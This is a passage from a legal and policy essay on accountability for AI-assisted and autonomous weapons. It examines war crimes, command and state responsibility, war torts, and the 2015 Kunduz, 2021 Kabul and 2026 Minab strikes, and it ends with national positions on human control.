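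Crootof notes that international tribunals have treated recklessness, a lower standard than intent, as enough for some war crimes. The ICRC's commentary describes a reckless person as one who accepts that something may happen without being certain of it. Under that standard, an operator who thought "that might be an ambulance" and fired anyway could be guilty. The ICC's wording appears stricter, since it requires a person to mean to cause a consequence or to know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe this as an old dispute that autonomous weapons have reopened. The operator in this case would meet neither standard, having never considered that the vehicle might be an ambulance.

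Article 25 covers others who take part in a crime, including by ordering or assisting it. The commander ordered strikes on military trucks, which is lawful. The software company supplied part of the means, but assisting is a crime only if done "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The company's purpose was to sell software. Another provision covers people who contribute to a group's crime, but only if the group acts with a common criminal purpose, and nobody here had one. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) likewise finds that it would usually be unreasonable to punish the programmers or manufacturers of autonomous weapons, who might not even foresee the harm.

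Crootof thinks criminal courts should acquit people who acted neither intentionally nor recklessly. The army could still discipline the operator, because the ICRC's commentary treats a failure to seek precise information as negligence that deserves at least disciplinary action.

### Command responsibility

Military commanders can also be guilty of failing to control their forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

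- the commander had effective control over the forces;
- the forces committed a crime as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew about the crime or should have known;
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it.

Proving that a commander "should have known" of a crime is much easier than proving that the commander knew. A commander who never asked why operators were approving strikes in six seconds would face some risk of conviction under this standard. But the operator in this case committed no crime, so the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

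The case for command responsibility is even weaker when a fully autonomous weapon causes the harm. Crootof points out that a weapon has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime. A commander cannot punish it, and may be unable to stop an attack that happens faster than a person can react. Courts could change the doctrine to treat weapons like subordinates, but they would then be punishing commanders for something other than tolerating crime.

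The human decision requirement helps here because it puts a person who can commit a crime under the commander's control. If the operator had seen the red cross and fired anyway, and the commander knew the operator had done this before, Article 28 could apply.

### State responsibility

Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is simple in the ambulance case because the operator and the commander are soldiers. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands" (quoted in Reisman, *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*).

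The breach is harder to establish, because IHL allows for some honest mistakes. Bo and colleagues note that lawyers have not settled when an unintended incident counts as a violation. Here, however, the army had to do everything feasible to verify the target. The operator had two minutes and a camera that could zoom in, so the failure to look was probably a violation in itself. It was not a war crime because, as Bo and colleagues observe, states have not made neglecting precautions an international crime. State responsibility is therefore the strongest existing route in this case.

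The state is not responsible for the company's errors unless it instructed, directed or controlled the work, or later adopted it as its own. It could still be responsible for failing to review the software before using it. An ally that supplied the software might share responsibility, but Bo and colleagues report disagreement about whether this requires intent to help with a violation or only a material contribution to one.

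Even a strong claim may go unheard, because the victims' own government normally has to bring it and may have political reasons not to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2016, Crootof counted 72 of the UN's 193 members that accepted it in general, not including China, France, Russia or the United States. Hathaway and Squires (2026) write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that civilians often receive nothing even when a state has acted unlawfully.

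State responsibility avoids the argument over whether the person or the machine was at fault, which can stall a criminal case. Crootof writes that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes mislabelled Iran Air Flight 655 as a fighter, while Kahn and colleagues say that the system was right and the crew was wrong. Either way, both the crew and the system belonged to the United States, which in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault.

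### Suing the army or the company

The families of the ambulance's crew and patients could try to sue in a national court. In a negligence claim, they would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the deaths. The six-second approval is good evidence of carelessness. In a product liability claim against the company, they would usually have to prove that a defect in the software caused the deaths.

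Claims against governments and weapons manufacturers face special obstacles in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 against the United States and companies that had helped to build the Aegis air defense system. The court held that federal law bars claims arising from combat, including those against the manufacturers.

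American military suppliers have a further defence that applies even outside combat. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not.

The buyer of a faulty weapon has more legal recourse than its victims. Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that otherwise "you don't really have liability in war". He contrasted this with self-driving cars, where companies such as Volvo intend to accept full responsibility for accidents and so have a strong reason to make their cars safe. If the army recovered money from the company for the faulty software, it would not be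 obliged to pass any of it on to the ambulance victims' families.

### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants states to pay for such harm without anyone having to prove a crime. Her 2016 article defines "war torts" as serious violations of IHL for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty of a war crime. A *tort* is a civil wrong, such as causing a road accident, for which the person responsible must compensate the victim.

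For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes *strict liability*, under which the state pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. National laws already apply this rule to keeping dangerous animals and to other hazardous activities. She argues mainly that it would be nearly impossible to prove which designer, programmer or officer was careless, and that a state that had to pay for every accident would have a reason to use the weapons less.

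Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes and 20 of them hit the wrong target. Careful checks could reduce this to five. Under a negligence rule, an army that made the checks would pay for none of those five. Under strict liability it would pay for all five, so it would also have to consider whether it needed all 1,000 strikes.

The 2016 proposal might not cover the ambulance, because it imposes strict liability for weapons that select and attack targets themselves, and here a person approved the strike. If it doesn't, the families would still have to prove a serious violation of IHL. *War Torts*, a later article by Crootof (2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. The families would then not have to prove a violation, and it would not matter whether a machine or a person chose the target, or whether either made a mistake.

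Crootof suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could bring cases for victims, so that families would not depend on their governments. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) argues that a permanent system would be better than a separate claims body for each popular cause, like the one states have proposed for Ukraine.

It is hard to see powerful states agreeing to this. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, few of which have entered into force. She replies that states may resist being accused of a crime rather than having to pay, and that many already make voluntary payments to civilians they harm. But when payments are voluntary, the state chooses the amount and the recipients, which is probably part of the appeal.

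War torts would also not settle which individuals are to blame. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and the officer who set up six-second approvals might never hear about them. Crootof intends war torts to complement criminal law, not replace it, but this doesn't help in cases where nobody can be convicted.

### Changing one fact at a time

Changing one fact in the ambulance case changes the results. In the first variation, both officers knew tests had shown that 5% of the vehicles the software marks as military trucks are something else. In the second, the company knows that an update has made the software ignore protective emblems but has told nobody. In the third, the operator has only six seconds before the chance to strike is gone.

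| Legal route | Known error rate | Hidden defect | No time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Possible if the court accepts recklessness | Unlikely | Possible if the operator saw the risk and the court accepts recklessness |
| Command responsibility | Possible only if the operator committed a crime | Unlikely | Possible only if the operator committed a crime |
| State responsibility | Stronger | Still strong, because the operator could have looked | Weaker, unless the army itself caused the rush |
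| Claim against the company | Weaker, because the software worked as described | Stronger, at least for the army | Little changed |
| War tort, 2022 version | State pays | State pays | State pays |

When the error rate is known, much depends on whether the court considers one strike or many. Each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the operator had no reason to think this strike would probably hit a civilian vehicle. But suppose the commander ordered strikes on 100 vehicles that day and nobody checked the labels. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one label is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The commander could be almost certain that the order would lead to a wrongful strike "in the ordinary course of events".

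A prosecutor would therefore want to count by mission, and the defence by target. The prosecutor's argument goes too far if the error rate is the only evidence, because every general who starts a long bombing campaign knows that some bombs will hit the wrong place. The argument would be stronger if the commander had refused to allow time for checks, or if tests had shown that the software often confused ambulances with trucks.

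The *hidden defect* helps the families only a little. By staying silent, the company might have lost the American contractor defence, which requires suppliers to report known dangers, but a court could still dismiss the claim because the deaths happened in combat. The company would probably not be guilty of a war crime either, since hiding a defect to protect its sales is not the same as wanting an ambulance destroyed. If a proper test would have revealed the defect, the state might also be at fault for not running one.

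Present international humanitarian law requires only feasible precautions, and an operator can check less in six seconds than in two minutes, so a lack of time helps the army's case. The law does not excuse firing at anything that might be a target, but a lawyer could argue that the operator did what the situation allowed. Under Gubrud and Altmann's proposed duty to hold fire, the lack of time would instead count against anyone who fired.

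### What the norm would change

Naming an accountable person in advance would not make that person guilty under the Rome Statute. An operator whose identity code is in the record may have mistaken an ambulance for a truck, and would then lack the intent and knowledge that the Statute generally requires.

The larger change would come from the duties that Gubrud and Altmann attach to the role. If a state included the duty to hold fire in the national law that the treaty requires, a prosecutor could ask whether the commander had enough information without the software's label. In the ambulance case the commander did not, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone knew about the red crosses. Gubrud and Altmann do not say what the penalty should be, or whether a commander who was careless but not reckless should face a criminal court.

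Gubrud preferred exactly one accountable person for each use of force, but did not explain why. A likely reason is that people who share responsibility can each assume that someone else has checked the target, and can blame one another afterwards. An officer who knows they alone will be blamed has more reason to look at the video.

The 2013 paper does not fully follow this preference. Gubrud and Altmann require an accountable commander and an accountable operator, who may be the same person. In the ambulance case they are different people, so both would be accountable under the treaty.

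Military lawyers disagree about who is responsible for the legal judgements behind an attack. Bo and colleagues describe one view on which international humanitarian law (IHL) makes a single person, such as the commander, responsible for all of them. On the other view, a group of people along the chain of command is responsible for them. A commander relies on what others decided earlier about the software and its tests. If they did that work badly, even a very careful commander may be unable to comply with the law.

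Gubrud and Altmann's rule that technical limits are no excuse is fair when the limits are visible. If the picture is too blurred to show what a vehicle is, the commander can hold fire. The rule is also fairer than it first seems in the hidden-defect case, because the defect affected only the label, which the officers were not supposed to rely on, and the video would have shown them that the label was wrong.

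But suppose the fault is in the video. The console freezes on an image of a real military truck from a minute earlier, while the clock in the corner still shows the current time. An operator who studies it for the full two minutes will make the same mistake. Holding that operator responsible would impose strict liability on an individual, who could face a criminal penalty rather than damages. The rule needs an exception for faults that a careful person could not have noticed, with the state remaining liable to the victims.

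### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the nearest human operator may be blamed despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

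One of her examples, which Crootof retells, is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled, and the pilots should have been able to recover. But the stall alarm went silent when the stall became too severe for the system to measure, and it started again whenever the pilot began to correct the stall. The designers had built an alarm that discouraged the right response, though it is easy to call the crash pilot error.

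The operator who approved the attack on the ambulance is in a similar position. Someone else chose a display with a large "MILITARY TRUCK" label and a small picture. A general may also have demanded ten approvals a minute, and the company may have trained the software on too few photographs of ambulances. The operator was the last person to act and the easiest to identify, so a rule that holds exactly one person accountable could place all the responsibility on the operator.

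Existing law gives the operator only limited protection. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime under orders has a defence only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The defence might succeed for an operator ordered to approve targets quickly, because such an order may not look manifestly unlawful. But Gubrud and Altmann's duty to refuse an inadequate system would still apply, even against a commander's wishes.

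Gubrud's example of the accountable person was a commanding officer, which partly answers the objection. A commander can usually slow the work down or ask for more staff, which an operator usually cannot do, so the commander is the better choice if only one person is held accountable. But commanders can also become crumple zones if their superiors supply poor software and demand quick results.

The engagement record could unintentionally make the problem worse. It shows the operator's screen, hands and commands in great detail, but contains nothing about the general's demand for speed or the company's test results. Investigators who rely on it will therefore have the most evidence about the operator, who is one of the people with the least power.

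### Dividing the responsibility

Responsibility doesn't have to work like a single parcel that one person carries. Boutin notes that the different forms of legal responsibility can apply to the same conduct at once, and the Rome Statute itself leaves the responsibility of states untouched when it deals with individuals. In the ambulance case, each person could answer for their own decision:

- The operator answers for approving the strike without looking at the video.
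- The commander answers for authorising strikes on that evidence and for how the team checked its targets.
- The general answers for demanding a pace that made proper checks impossible.
- The officials who bought the software answer for whether they tested it on ambulances.
- The company answers for any defect that it knew about and hid.
- The state pays the families.

Sharing responsibility can be compatible with Gubrud's preference for having one person responsible. A single named commander could answer for the decision to fire, while others answer for what they did beforehand. Holding the commander solely responsible for the whole disaster would be a mistake, because it would remove much of the pressure on the people who design, buy and test the system.

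Responsibility can be divided among so many people that each person's share is too small to matter. The buyer may have relied on the company's figures, the general on the buyer, and the operator on the general's orders. Bo and colleagues warn that when many people contribute to a breach, it may be difficult to find where anyone failed in a duty. They recommend that, before using such weapons, states decide who must do what, when and where. But Crootof points out that courts regularly sort out the roles of several defendants in criminal and tort cases.

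To make this work, a state would also have to keep records from earlier stages, including test reports, software updates and orders about the pace of work. It could seal these in the same way as the record of the strike. In the ambulance case, an investigator could then see that the operator took six seconds and whether a superior had set that pace.

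## What consequences follow, and for whom

The state that carried out an attack controls nearly every step between the attack and a punishment. An engagement record would help at some of those steps, but a case can still stall at the others, even when everyone involved knows who gave the order.

### From the strike to a consequence

In the ambulance example, the operator believes the missile destroyed a military truck, so nobody in the army has a reason to report anything. The first news of a mistake will probably come from relatives, a local reporter or an aid organisation. After that, the case has to pass through roughly these steps:

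| Step | Who controls it | How it can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | The crew and their commander | They do not know that they hit the wrong target, or do not admit it |
| Preservation of records | The unit that made the strike | Someone deletes the video, or the system overwrites it |
| Investigation | Usually the military command that ran the operation | The command dismisses the allegation or asks only narrow questions |
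| Disclosure | The defence ministry | The ministry classifies the findings or delays them |
| Discipline or trial | Commanders and military prosecutors | They decide that it was an honest mistake |
| Payment to victims | The army or the ministry | The payment is voluntary, and nobody makes it |
| Action against the state | Usually the victims' government | No court has jurisdiction |

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would help most with preserving records, since a state could no longer alter a sealed record unnoticed. It would help somewhat with the investigation. Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to make it easier to trace an attack to particular people, and opaque AI to make it harder. They also recommend that states tell one another how they investigate harmful incidents. The scheme would help much less with the last three steps, where a state may have all the facts and still do nothing.

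Three American strikes show how far the facts alone lead. Software that proposes targets played a reported part only in the most recent.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital. US Central Command, which directed American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East, published a redacted version of its investigation almost seven months later.

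The investigators established who had decided what. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led their sensors to an empty field, so they settled on the nearest large building that fitted a description from soldiers on the ground. This was the hospital, roughly 400 metres from the right building. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and part of their communications equipment had failed. Shortly before firing, they sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

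Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands, suspension or removal from command, but none stood trial. The investigation found that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but Central Command did not consider this a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and promised money for rebuilding.

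MSF wanted an outside inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, drone crews followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. A Hellfire missile then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

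The military at first defended the strike, but journalists found evidence against its account. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) recalls that the Defense Department then accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the case and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. He also found that a child was visible, but easy to miss, in the drone's video two minutes before the launch.

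In December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. It offered the relatives condolence payments and help to leave the country.

People chose the target, watched it for hours and gave the order, so this strike met the human decision requirement about as fully as any strike could. The military had the video and knew who had made the decision. It had some reason to be lenient, because a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier, and the crews expected another attack. But if those circumstances excuse everyone involved, the decision-maker faces no consequences even after being identified.

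### Minab, 2026

The destruction of the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the most serious recent case in which reporters have linked AI-assisted targeting to civilian deaths. The quality of the evidence varies considerably.

*Well established.* A strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on a school day and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but the authorities had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the strike.

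American forces very probably fired the missile, though Washington has not officially accepted this. An official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said the military had concluded this in a preliminary assessment within two weeks. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the same. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he still said, "I don't think it was us."

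Central Command took the coordinates from an intelligence database that still listed the building as part of the base, according to unnamed officials cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The officials said that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019 but that the note never reached the people who chose targets.

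Officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes included excessive reliance on AI, old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used the Maven system to prepare target lists at that pace, and some reportedly expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

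Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. A person could have entered the wrong label years before any AI was involved, and software could later have moved the label into an attack plan before anyone checked it. The September account comes from people who had seen more of the inquiry, but nobody outside the government can test either version while the findings remain secret.

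The public evidence also doesn't show who approved the target or what they saw. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus thinks a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was still unconfirmed almost eight months after the strike. An engagement record could settle the question quickly.

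The inquiry got quite far. Investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to the people who fired the missile. An officer from outside Central Command took over, and members of Congress say he submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. Central Command then held on to it. In July, lawmakers demanded its publication (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report back until after the elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 23 October.

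According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the UN mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission therefore classed the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that American failures went "beyond mere negligence". Human Rights Watch had also rejected the idea that the strike was a blameless mistake. But the mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than a criminal court's, and the mission can't punish anyone. The State Department said that it did not find the report credible.

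### Did it matter who decided?

| | Kunduz | Kabul | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | About 156 |
| Official admission | Within days | After 19 days | None by September 2026 |
| Official findings | Redacted report after almost seven months | Summary after about two months | Unpublished in late October 2026 |
| Penalties | 16 administrative, no trials | None | None made public |

In the first two cases the military knew who had decided, and in the third it had the means to find out. The consequences still ranged from sixteen reprimands and similar measures to nothing. Three famous strikes are a small sample, but most strikes attract less attention from journalists and legislators, so they are unlikely to lead to more punishment.

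The consequences depended more on how the military classified the error than on whether it could name the person responsible. American courts-martial have convicted soldiers who killed civilians on purpose, such as Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who received a life sentence for murdering 16 Afghans in 2012. A mistaken strike usually damages a career at most. Even convicted soldiers may be pardoned, as Clint Lorance was by President Trump in 2019. Lorance, an officer, had been convicted of murder after he ordered his soldiers to fire on unarmed Afghans.

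Payments are also a weak incentive. At the Kunduz rate, the United States would owe the Minab families $936,000 for 156 deaths, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile.

Knowing who made the decision is still useful. Central Command could not have reprimanded the right people after Kunduz without knowing who they were, and a record of the decision-maker would at least stop a government from blaming a machine or another country. But the cases suggest that a treaty that only required identifying the decision-maker would change little.

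### Penalties and the duty to refuse

Besides inquiries by the treaty organisation, Gubrud and Altmann wanted national penalties for breaches and a legal duty on soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part and to report what they knew. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions already require members to set penalties in national law, so the proposal for national penalties has precedents.

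They did not fix any penalties or list the offences. The most useful offences would be ones that a prosecutor could prove without showing what an officer was thinking. Three candidates follow naturally from the treaty's other duties:

- using a weapon without a working recorder;
- failing to keep the record of an attack;
- ordering someone to operate a weapon that does not give them proper control.

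A court can establish fairly easily that a record is missing, but the commander's lawyers would contest whether the commander had enough information, which is much more open to argument.

The 2013 paper lets the treaty organisation ask a state for a record, but does not mention giving it to a judge. A defence ministry could therefore satisfy international inspectors and still refuse to show the same file to its own country's courts. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring states to give courts any record that the organisation may request, in closed session if necessary. A judge could use the hash to check that the ministry had not altered the file.

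The duty to refuse extends beyond the operator. An engineer would have to decline to write an update that lets a drone fire without a human command, and a procurement official would have to decline to buy it. Such people often know more about how a system actually works than the soldiers who use it, and they have more time to object.

But people can refuse only what they recognise as wrong. At Minab, a planner who saw a military compound on the screen had no obvious reason to object to that target. The planner might have objected to the pace, since nobody can examine 1,000 targets properly in a day without a large staff. However, Gubrud and Altmann's duty to refuse concerns inadequate weapons and forbidden attacks and does not cover workload.

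Minab also shows why a duty to report needs somebody whose job is to receive the report and act on it. The analyst who flagged the changes in 2019 acted conscientiously, but Bloomberg's sources say the finding went into a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

People who report violations also need protection, which the 2013 paper leaves out. A soldier who refuses an order risks a court-martial, and an engineer who discloses a secret programme risks prison. A treaty could let people report directly to the implementing organisation and forbid states from punishing them for it, though few defence ministries would welcome that.

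Harsh penalties can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Aviation investigators generally keep accident inquiries apart from disciplinary proceedings, because pilots who expect punishment hide their mistakes. A drone crew that faced prison every time it hit the wrong target would have a strong reason not to look closely at the wreckage. A sensible compromise is to treat people who promptly report honest errors leniently and to punish concealment severely. This would probably produce more reports, but some people who killed civilians carelessly would keep their jobs.

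### Body cameras and Taser logs

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme might prevent some bad attacks simply because operators know the system is recording them. Armies have not tested this, but police forces have run large trials of something similar.

In the best-known trial of police cameras, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, 2019) compared officers in Washington, D.C., who were randomly assigned to wear cameras with officers who went without. More than 2,000 officers took part. The cameras made no statistically detectable difference to how often officers used force or how often civilians complained.

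An earlier trial in Rialto, a small city in California, had the opposite result. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police*, randomly assigned 988 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without.

The apparent drop of more than half rests on only 25 incidents. If cameras made no difference and each incident was equally likely to fall on either kind of shift, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The same officers worked both kinds of shift, so habits from one may have carried over to the other. The Washington result deserves more weight, though it comes from one police department that had already spent years under federal pressure to reduce its use of force.

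Such differences may be due to how much choice officers have over recording. In a 2016 analysis of ten trials, Ariel and colleagues found that force fell by 37% where officers kept the cameras on throughout an encounter and warned people about them, and rose by 71% where officers chose when to record. Officers may have switched cameras on because an encounter was already turning violent, so these figures do not prove that discretion caused the increase, but they are still a good reason to prefer recorders that nobody can switch off.

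Many Tasers automatically log the date, time and duration of each trigger pull. In 2007 Canadian police stunned Robert Dziekański, a Polish traveller, with a Taser at Vancouver airport, and he died. The Taser's log recorded five trigger pulls. A public inquiry examined the officers' accounts alongside the log and a bystander's video. Courts later convicted two of the four officers of perjury, but nobody stood trial for the death.

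The log alone would have been weaker evidence. It records that someone pulled the trigger, but not whether the current reached a person or why the officer fired, and the clocks in older models drift. A glass box that registers a launch has the same limits. The case also suggests that records may be most reliable for catching people who lie about an attack afterwards. It is only anecdotal evidence on whether logging changes conduct.

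It is doubtful how much of this carries over to war, and most of the differences between war and policing would probably weaken the effect. A police officer's victim usually lives in the same country and can hire a lawyer and perhaps get the footage into court, which a drone operator's victim usually can't do. An army at war also makes far too many strikes for supervisors to review nearly every one, as police supervisors can with uses of force in a quiet city. Some operators may also take pride in recordings of successful strikes, as in Ukraine's points programme.

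Drone crews have been recorded for years. The crews in Kabul knew that the system was saving their video, but this did not prevent the mistake. The recording done by a glass box would therefore add little deterrence. If the box changed behaviour, it would be because an outsider could later demand the footage, and the police trials did not test that.

### Secrecy and the courts

Secrecy does the most damage at the disclosure stage, because almost every later stage depends on what is disclosed. Families need evidence to bring a claim, and legislators need to see a report before they can hold hearings on it. Governments have legitimate reasons to hide a sensor's performance or an informant's identity. Those reasons justify redacting parts of a report, as Central Command did after Kunduz, but they hardly justify withholding the cause of a mistake until after an election.

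International courts are a limited remedy. The International Criminal Court can normally try crimes only if they took place on a member's territory or if a member's citizen committed them, and neither Iran nor the United States is a member. The UN Security Council could refer the Minab strike to the court, but the United States could veto the referral.

Iran could also accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, but it has a strong reason not to. The declaration would let the court examine crimes by Iranian officials in the same situation, and the UN mission that blamed the United States for Minab also found that the Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests.

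Afghanistan is a member of the International Criminal Court, so the court had jurisdiction over the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. In 2020 its judges authorised an investigation that could have covered American forces. The next year the prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would focus on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give other suspects lower priority, partly for lack of resources. The United States had already sanctioned his predecessor, and it sanctioned Khan in February 2025. Even without such pressure, a mistaken strike would be hard to prosecute because the court requires proof of intent and knowledge.

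Suing the United States before the International Court of Justice has also become harder. Iran's suit over Flight 655, which ended in the 1996 settlement, relied partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2018.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm work since 2025

Nobody lost a job over the Kabul strike, but it helped change the Pentagon. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and, at Congress's direction, set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre's work included updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces may not attack.

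Hegseth cut the centre sharply after he took office in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to those lists. Bloomberg's sources said the number of people working on civilian harm across the department fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

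Some of the problems predated the cuts. Bryant said that the lists were already known to be out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note went astray in 2019, before Hegseth arrived. Even the old team would have struggled with the pace. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, without sleep, would have had about 14 minutes for each, and one person would have had less than a minute and a half. Still, the cuts removed one of the last chances to catch an old error, as well as people who would have pressed for answers afterwards.

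The clearest known consequences of Minab are changes to procedures and software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting rules and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has given Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Such a function might well have flagged a school whose painted walls and football pitch were visible in a commercial satellite image from 2018. Software that can only warn against an attack also fits the human decision requirement, but someone still has to read the warning and have the time and authority to act on it.

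## How far states have accepted the norm

In September 2026 the governments in the GGE agreed by consensus that responsibility for using an autonomous weapon cannot pass to a machine. This comes close to the accountability that Gubrud and Altmann asked for, but the governments agreed on no means of enforcing it. Their text also does not require a person to decide on each use of force or give outsiders a way to check compliance.

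### The American directive

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and the White House has since announced an order for a further update. The 2023 text requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

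The United States has deliberately avoided setting a single threshold for human input, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre that studies the law of war. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. For example, a defence against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

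An officer might send 40 drones to destroy any armoured vehicles they find in a valley. This would not meet the human decision requirement, because nobody decides to attack each vehicle. Under the directive, the officer may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, provided that the weapon had passed its tests and reviews. The directive mainly governs how weapons are built and approved, so it barely addresses the decision to attack a particular vehicle.

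Its scope is wide, however. The annotated text from CNAS (2023) shows that it covers both lethal and non-lethal force, as well as guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It is closer in scope to Gubrud and Altmann's clause than the GGE's text is.

The US directive also requires rigorous "verification", meaning that American engineers check that a weapon works as intended. No foreign inspector checks afterwards who ordered an attack. Commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain accountable, but only to their own government.

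In March 2026 the American delegation to the GGE rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, the delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would hamper American forces against enemies who ignored them.

The new American wording could condemn a careless approval that would satisfy a rule requiring only a human command. The operator who approved the strike on the ambulance after six seconds acted in good faith, because they honestly believed it was a truck. But they had two minutes and a camera that could zoom in, so it would be hard to argue that they took care. The wording's weakness is that it does not settle when the judgement must happen. A commander could exercise good faith and care in releasing a weapon that then chose every target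 itself.

### Russia, China and Türkiye

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law. But its delegate told the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September 2026 that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide", according to a United Nations transcript. Each state would then set its own standard and would be unlikely to fail it.

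China's language is much closer to the norm. Its delegates say that autonomous weapons must always remain under human control, and it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains how little China would ban. In a 2022 working paper, China defined an unacceptable weapon by five traits:

- it is lethal;
- nobody can intervene while it operates;
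- nobody can terminate its operation;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it evolves in ways that people do not control.

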